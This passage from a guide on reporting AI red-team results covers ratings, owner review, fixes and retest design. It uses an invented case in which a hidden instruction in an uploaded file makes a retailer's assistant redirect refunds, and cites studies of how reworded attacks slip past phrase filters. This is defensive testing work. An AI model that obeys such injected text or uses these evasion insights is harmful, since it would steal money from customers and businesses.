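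A report should lead with the worst result that the testers demonstrated, not the worst they can imagine. If they showed that an attacker could steal refunds, the report can say so, as long as the same sentence states how often the attack worked and under what conditions. "Attackers can empty customers' bank accounts" would be an exaggeration, because nothing in the test supports that claim. Good results also belong on the first page, after the problem that needs a decision.

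Sometimes the worst result isn't very bad. If the retailer's testers had found only the rude replies, they should have opened by saying that they found no serious weakness and describing how much they tested. Testers shouldn't promote a minor finding to make a report look more valuable.

### Letting the owner correct facts but not soften conclusions

The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers review the draft with the system owner and other departments "for factual errors." This is useful because the owner may know about a safeguard the testers missed, but it also gives the owner a chance to make the findings sound less serious.

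The Columbia board described a more extreme conflict at NASA, where shuttle programs paid for their own safety oversight. It warned that "programs sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." A testing firm that hopes to be hired again has a similar reason to be agreeable.

Testers can usually tell a correction from softening by asking what new fact supports the change. In the retailer example, the owner might make these requests:

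| Owner's request | Testers' response |
|---|---|
| "The refund limit is $150, not $200." | Check the settings and correct the figure. |
| "On the live system, staff approve every refund over $50." | Ask for proof, then lower the estimated loss and explain why. |
| "Don't call it theft." | Agree to "misdirected refunds" for the test itself, since no real money moved, but keep the warning that an attacker could steal. |
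| "Call it unexpected refund behavior." | Refuse, because readers wouldn't know that an attacker gets the money. |
| "It only works 15 percent of the time, so rate it low." | Keep the rating, because the attacker can try again. |
| "Leave it out, because we're about to fix it." | Keep the finding and add the planned date of the fix. |

NASA's managers expected engineers to show that Columbia was in danger but denied them the pictures they needed to do so. The board argued that an organization doing dangerous work should have to prove that it is safe. Similarly, if the retailer's owner believes that the fraud alerts would stop the attack, the owner should arrange a test. Until the alerts are tested, the report should list them as an unknown, not a defense.

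The contract can set the rules for the review before anyone knows the results. The owner should send requests in writing, and the testers should keep every draft and have the final word on their own report. If the owner still disagrees with a rating, the testers can print the objection next to the finding, under the owner's name. Executives should receive the testers' summary unchanged, along with the owner's final report, so they can see where the two differ and ask about it.

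### How a reader can find a buried risk

A reader who is short of time can start with the table of findings, ignore the ratings at first, and ask what an attacker would gain from each finding. The reader can also search the whole document for words such as "payment," "refund," "password," "administrator" and "customer data," because a serious result may be in an appendix or under a dull heading.

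If the summary gives an average, the reader should ask for the worst single result. If the report uses phrases such as "unexpected behavior" or "opportunity for improvement", the reader should ask what happened. The reader can also ask the testers which problem they would fix if they could fix only one. If that problem isn't on the first page, the reader should ask them to move it there before the report goes to anyone else.

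## Writing recommendations that can be carried out and retested

Executives who read about the misdirected refunds (result A) on the first page will want them fixed. In the first draft of the invented retailer report, engineers looking up the recommendation would find only "improve input validation."

Input validation means checking that data has the expected form before a program uses it. It works well for a date or a price, because a program can reject anything else. But customers can upload files containing any text, and the hidden instruction in result A consists of ordinary sentences. An engineer could follow the advice by banning one file type, mark the job as done, and leave the attack working.

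"Strengthen the guardrails" is too vague, because people use "guardrails" for a model's training, its system prompt and any filters around it. Readers can test a recommendation by asking an engineer what they would change first and how they would know when to stop. If the engineer has to guess, the testers need to rewrite the recommendation.

### The parts of a usable recommendation

A usable recommendation has seven parts. This one is for result A, with invented details:

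| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The refund system pays any account the assistant names, and text in an uploaded file can change that account |
| Component to change | The refund system |
| Change | Reject a refund unless the order qualifies for one and the money goes back to the payment method the customer used |
| Owner | The head of payments engineering |
| Deadline | Four weeks |
| Side effects | Customers whose cards have expired will have to contact staff |
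| Test | Requests that break either rule, sent straight to the refund system, all fail |

The change needs both rules. If the refund system checked only the account, nobody could redirect another customer's refund, but a criminal could still place an order, use the file to get a refund to their own card, and keep the goods.

Stating the cause can save work, because several findings may share it. For example, the same change would stop thieves from using data from the supplier's log store to redirect refunds. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests setting criteria for when findings point to a systemic problem that individual patches won't solve.

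The owner should be one person, because a problem that seems to belong to somebody else can stay open indefinitely. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 web hosting companies and agencies in 11 countries about how they handle reports of security flaws. The companies generally removed scam pages and malware, but left website owners to deal with the flaws that had let attackers in. The retailer's engineers might similarly wait for the model's provider to fix result A, while the provider regards refunds as the retailer's business.

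*AI Security Priorities* gives example deadlines of two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four weeks for high-priority ones. Two weeks is a long time if criminals are already taking money, so an urgent finding also needs a step that somebody can take the same day.

Testers often leave out a fix's side effects, perhaps because mentioning them makes the fix less attractive. But if the retailer's customer service staff first learn about the expired cards from angry customers, they may press the engineers to undo the fix.

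### Evidence that detail gets flaws fixed

In the closest experiments, researchers warned strangers about security problems on their websites and networks. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used reports of websites spreading malware. Within 16 days, 62 percent of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, compared with 45 percent of those that received none. Notices with only a minimal description worked about as well as no notice.

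In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) ran a larger experiment with less clear results. They contacted thousands of organizations about three problems: industrial control systems exposed to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other networks with traffic. They varied who received the warning and how much it explained. Some emails were short, some added a link to more information, and some described the problem and possible remedies in full.

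Detailed emails sent directly to the network's operator worked best. After two weeks, the share of contacts who had fixed at least one system was 2.4 times as high as in the comparison group for the firewall gaps, and three times as high for the control systems. But even the best approach got no more than 18 percent of contacts to act. Many of those fixed only some of their systems, and a second round of emails had no effect. No kind of message made a significant difference for the servers used in flood attacks.

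The experiment is only weak evidence that detail itself makes emails more effective. Detailed emails were about 56 percent more effective than short ones after two days, but the gap then shrank and was not statistically significant. Detail did seem to reduce requests for more information. The researchers sent each version to about the same number of contacts, but of the 23 who asked for more information, 15 had received the short email without a link and 3 the detailed one.

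Later experiments focused more on who sends the warning and how. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* found that detailed reports increased the cleanup of infected websites, but found no evidence that reports from a well-known sender worked better. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, tried to reach the owners of more than 24,000 web domains. Letters, phone calls and social media worked slightly better than email but took more effort.

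In the most recent of these experiments, *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) notified the owners of 581 hacked German websites. Within eight weeks, 42 percent had fixed the problem, a significantly higher share than among owners who got no warning. Neither the sender (a university, a hosting company or the government) nor a mention of damage to the site's reputation made a significant difference. When the researchers phoned owners who hadn't acted, many said they had overlooked the emails or taken them for spam.

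A paying client will probably read the report, so hired testers can expect higher response rates than these. The evidence for including detail comes mainly from Vasek and Moore's old study, but a few extra lines in a recommendation take little effort to write.

### Where a fix can go

Engineers can change an AI system in at least six places, and only some of those changes can guarantee anything.

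| Place | What a fix there can do | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Make many attacks fail more often, through more training or a newer model | That any attack always fails |
| The system prompt | Tell the model how to behave, within minutes and at almost no cost | That the model obeys |
| Filters | Block known attacks, or exact strings such as a password | That they recognize new wording |
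| Retrieval (the search that fetches documents for the model) | Keep data away from the model if the customer has no right to see it | Safety from documents the model has to read |
| Tool permissions | Block an action, whatever the model requests | That every permitted action is appropriate |
| Human approval | Catch a strange request that no rule covers | That a busy person notices it |

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft's red team advise engineers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. On this view, a dependable fix limits what the model receives or what its output can cause.

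*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) supports this view. It reports attacks on an assistant whose system prompt contained secrets. Rules in the prompt and filters on incoming messages all eventually failed, but a fixed check on the assistant's replies, written in ordinary code, stopped all 15,000 attacks.

That result probably overstates how well the check works. The researchers detected leaks by searching for much the same strings as the check did, so both could have missed a secret in altered form. Several of them also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defenses. Their simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt where possible.

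A fix in the wrong place may do nothing. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) ran the same attacks on four small programs that imitate AI applications. The program without defenses had 40 findings, and one with only a filter for suspicious phrases had 25. A program with only limits on the size and frequency of requests had 6, all of them about tools that anyone could use without logging in. Those disappeared only in the program with every defense, including a login for the tools. Real assistants are less predictable than these programs, but if their tools had no login, a phrase filter would still leave them open to anyone.

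Human approval depends on the reviewer seeing accurate information. The hidden instruction may also have shaped the assistant's summary, so the retailer's staff should not approve refunds from that summary alone. They should see the order and the destination account as the payment system records them.

### A Microsoft flaw with a fix outside the model

Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, describes in one case study an application that used generative AI to process video. The testers found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program that handles video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems the attacker couldn't reach directly. This could expose internal resources and give the attacker more privileges.

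The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without access to the network's resources. Retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt would not have fixed the flaw, which was in FFmpeg.

The update removes the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage if FFmpeg has another one. A good recommendation would include both changes and a separate test for each. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need more than one fix, and that a fix can create new risks.

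### Fixing result A in three steps

In step 14 of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises organizations to make improvements in stages: emergency, provisional and fundamental. It also recommends combining measures that prevent an attack, detect it and respond to it. For result A, the retailer's testers could propose these steps:

| Step | Change | Deadline | Side effect | What it leaves open |
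|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Disconnect the assistant from the refund system and have staff issue all refunds | The day executives decide | Customers wait longer | Staff can still make mistakes |
| Interim | Let the assistant issue refunds again only if the conversation has no uploaded file and no change of refund account. Staff approve the rest, and the fraud team gets an alert about any unusual account | Two weeks | Some customers still wait | Hidden instructions elsewhere, such as in the help pages |
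| Lasting | Have the refund system enforce the two rules on orders and payment methods | Four weeks | Customers with expired cards have to contact staff | Errors in the rules about which orders qualify |

The interim step mentions changes of account because thieves could use the log store's data without uploading a file. If the testers had considered only result A, they would have reopened that route.

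The plan should also state when each step ends. The retailer can drop the interim restrictions only once the lasting fix passes its retest, even if that takes longer than four weeks. The fraud team needs a procedure for reversing a payment if an attack still succeeds.

### How many attempts a retest needs

The institute suggests verifying a fix by checking the system's settings, reviewing documents or attacking the system again. If the fix is a filter, only another attack shows whether it works.

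If the hidden instruction still succeeded 15 percent of the time, the chance of 19 failed attempts in a row would be less than 5 percent. By the formula used for result C, 19 failed attempts in a row therefore rule out the old rate with 95 percent confidence, but the new rate could still be as high as 14.6 percent. To show that it is below 1 percent with the same confidence, the testers need 299 failed attempts in a row.

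The old rate was an estimate, with an interval of 7 to 29 percent. If the true rate was 7 percent, an unfixed assistant would get through 19 attempts without a failure about a quarter of the time. Ruling out a 7 percent rate takes 42 attempts without a failure.

Even a 1 percent success rate may be too high when attackers can keep trying. Criminals who tried the file ten times on each of 100 orders would still get about $1,900, compared with about $16,000 at the old rate.

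The lasting fix doesn't have this problem, because the refund system is ordinary code that should treat the same request the same way each time. The testers can bypass the assistant and try to break each rule with requests sent directly to the refund system, including less obvious ones such as a second refund for the same order. They may learn more about this fix from twenty well-chosen requests than from 299 conversations with the assistant.

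### Why a retest must vary the attack

The upload filter could pass 299 attempts with the original file by blocking only that file. Maiorano had a language model reword each of 60 attack templates in five ways, keeping the purpose but avoiding the telltale words. The phrase filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. The limits on request size and frequency remained as effective because they don't depend on wording.

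*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about published benchmarks. A fixed list of attacks measures whether a defense recognizes known attacks but not whether it still works when an attacker rewrites them.

The number of attacks a tester tries also affects the result. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, none of the defenses that relied on the model had failed completely after 250 attacks, but all of them had before 3,000, usually suddenly after a long run of unsuccessful attacks. A tester who stopped at 250 would have overestimated every one of these defenses.

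A retest can also pass for the wrong reason. In one of Maiorano's programs, a limit on requests per second cut off an attack before it reached the step that leaked data. The leak seemed fixed, although nothing in that program was designed to prevent it. An attacker who sent requests more slowly might have succeeded.

A full retest for result A could look like this:

| Check | Amount | Result needed to pass |
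|---|---|---|
| The original file with the new defenses off | 40 attempts | At least one success, to show that the attack still works on the current model |
| The original file with the defenses on | 42 attempts | No success |
| New files with different wording, formats and aims | 300 files, once each | No success |
| A tester who knows about the fix and adapts to the assistant's replies | Two days | No success |
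| Requests that break the refund system's rules | 20 requests | The system rejects all of them |
| Ordinary refunds | 100 requests | Every customer who is owed a refund gets it |

If one model writes all 300 new files from the same example, they will resemble each other and provide less evidence than 300 independent files. The testers should also count how often the assistant requests a bad refund, not just how often one goes through. Otherwise, the refund system's rules could block bad refunds and hide the filter's failure.

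The retailer and the testers should agree on the pass marks in advance, because afterward they may be tempted to decide that one successful attack in 300 is good enough. Someone other than the engineer who built the fix should run the retest, and the original contract should include its cost.

The attacks remain useful after the retest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning them into automatic tests that every new version must pass before release. The retailer would need to add new wordings from time to time, or these tests would become another fixed list.

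### What if the testers don't know the system?

Outside testers may see a system for only a week or two, and engineers have good reason to distrust a fix prescribed by someone who hasn't read their code. The retailer's testers might insist that every refund go to the original card without knowing that some customers pay with gift cards, or that changing the refund system requires a supplier's help.

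Microsoft and the Japanese institute divide the work to avoid this problem. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. The institute lets testers suggest fixes but leaves the choice to the system owner.

Testers can accept this division and still be specific by stating the property a fix must secure. For result A, the property could be that nothing the assistant reads can change where a refund goes or whether an order qualifies for one. The engineers can decide how to achieve that, and the testers can check it without knowing the method.

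The property that a recommendation requires has to be achievable. No known defense can guarantee that "the assistant never follows instructions in a file", so engineers given that requirement would do their best and still fail the retest. When money is at risk, it is safer to specify what must not happen to the money than how the model must behave.

A small company without security engineers may not know how to act on a recommendation that states only the property the system must have. The testers can add one possible fix and label it as a suggestion. If they also sell the product they suggest, they should say so.

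### How often flaws in AI applications get fixed

The latest repair rates come from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyzes more than 16,500 penetration tests by Cobalt, a company that sells them. Cobalt's clients had resolved 38 percent of the high-risk findings in AI and LLM applications, up from 21 percent a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

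The typical organization resolved 86 percent of all its high-risk findings, compared with 38 percent of serious AI findings resolved. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 86 percent describes a typical client and the 38 percent is a share of findings. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) puts the unresolved share of serious AI flaws at "2 out of 3," a little more than the 62 percent implied by the 38 percent figure.

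These rates don't show why AI flaws stay open. Vague recommendations may be one reason, but some clients may be waiting for a model provider to act or may have accepted the risk. Cyentia Institute links faster repairs to continuous testing, which Cobalt sells, but organizations that test continuously may already take security more seriously.

In the same report's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57 percent of top executives said their organization consistently meets its repair deadlines, but only 15 percent of the people doing the work agreed. An executive at the retailer would therefore learn more from the retest results than from asking whether repairs are on schedule.

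### Reporting a risk that remains

Some risks can't be removed completely. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. The report or a later update should then state what remains and who has accepted it. For the rude replies in result B, an entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
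| What remains | A customer who uses a jailbreak can still make the assistant rude |
| How often | 4 of 40 attempts with a new output filter, down from 30 of 40 (95 percent interval now 4 to 23 percent) |
| What limits the harm | Only the person who sent the jailbreak sees the reply |
| Who accepted it | The head of customer service, on November 20, 2026 |
| When to review it | In six months, after any change of model, or if a customer gets a rude reply without a jailbreak |

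Only someone at the retailer can accept a risk that the testers describe. "Risk accepted" without a name often means nobody made a decision. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests recording red teaming and later fixes in the organization's risk register (its running list of known risks), where the records will outlast the report.

Result A needs an entry too, even after the lasting fix passes its retest. The refund system would then reject bad requests, but the assistant might still follow a hidden instruction to make them. If the retailer marks the finding "fixed" and later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, an attacker could use the same kind of file to steal parcels. The entry should require a new test before the assistant gets any new tool.
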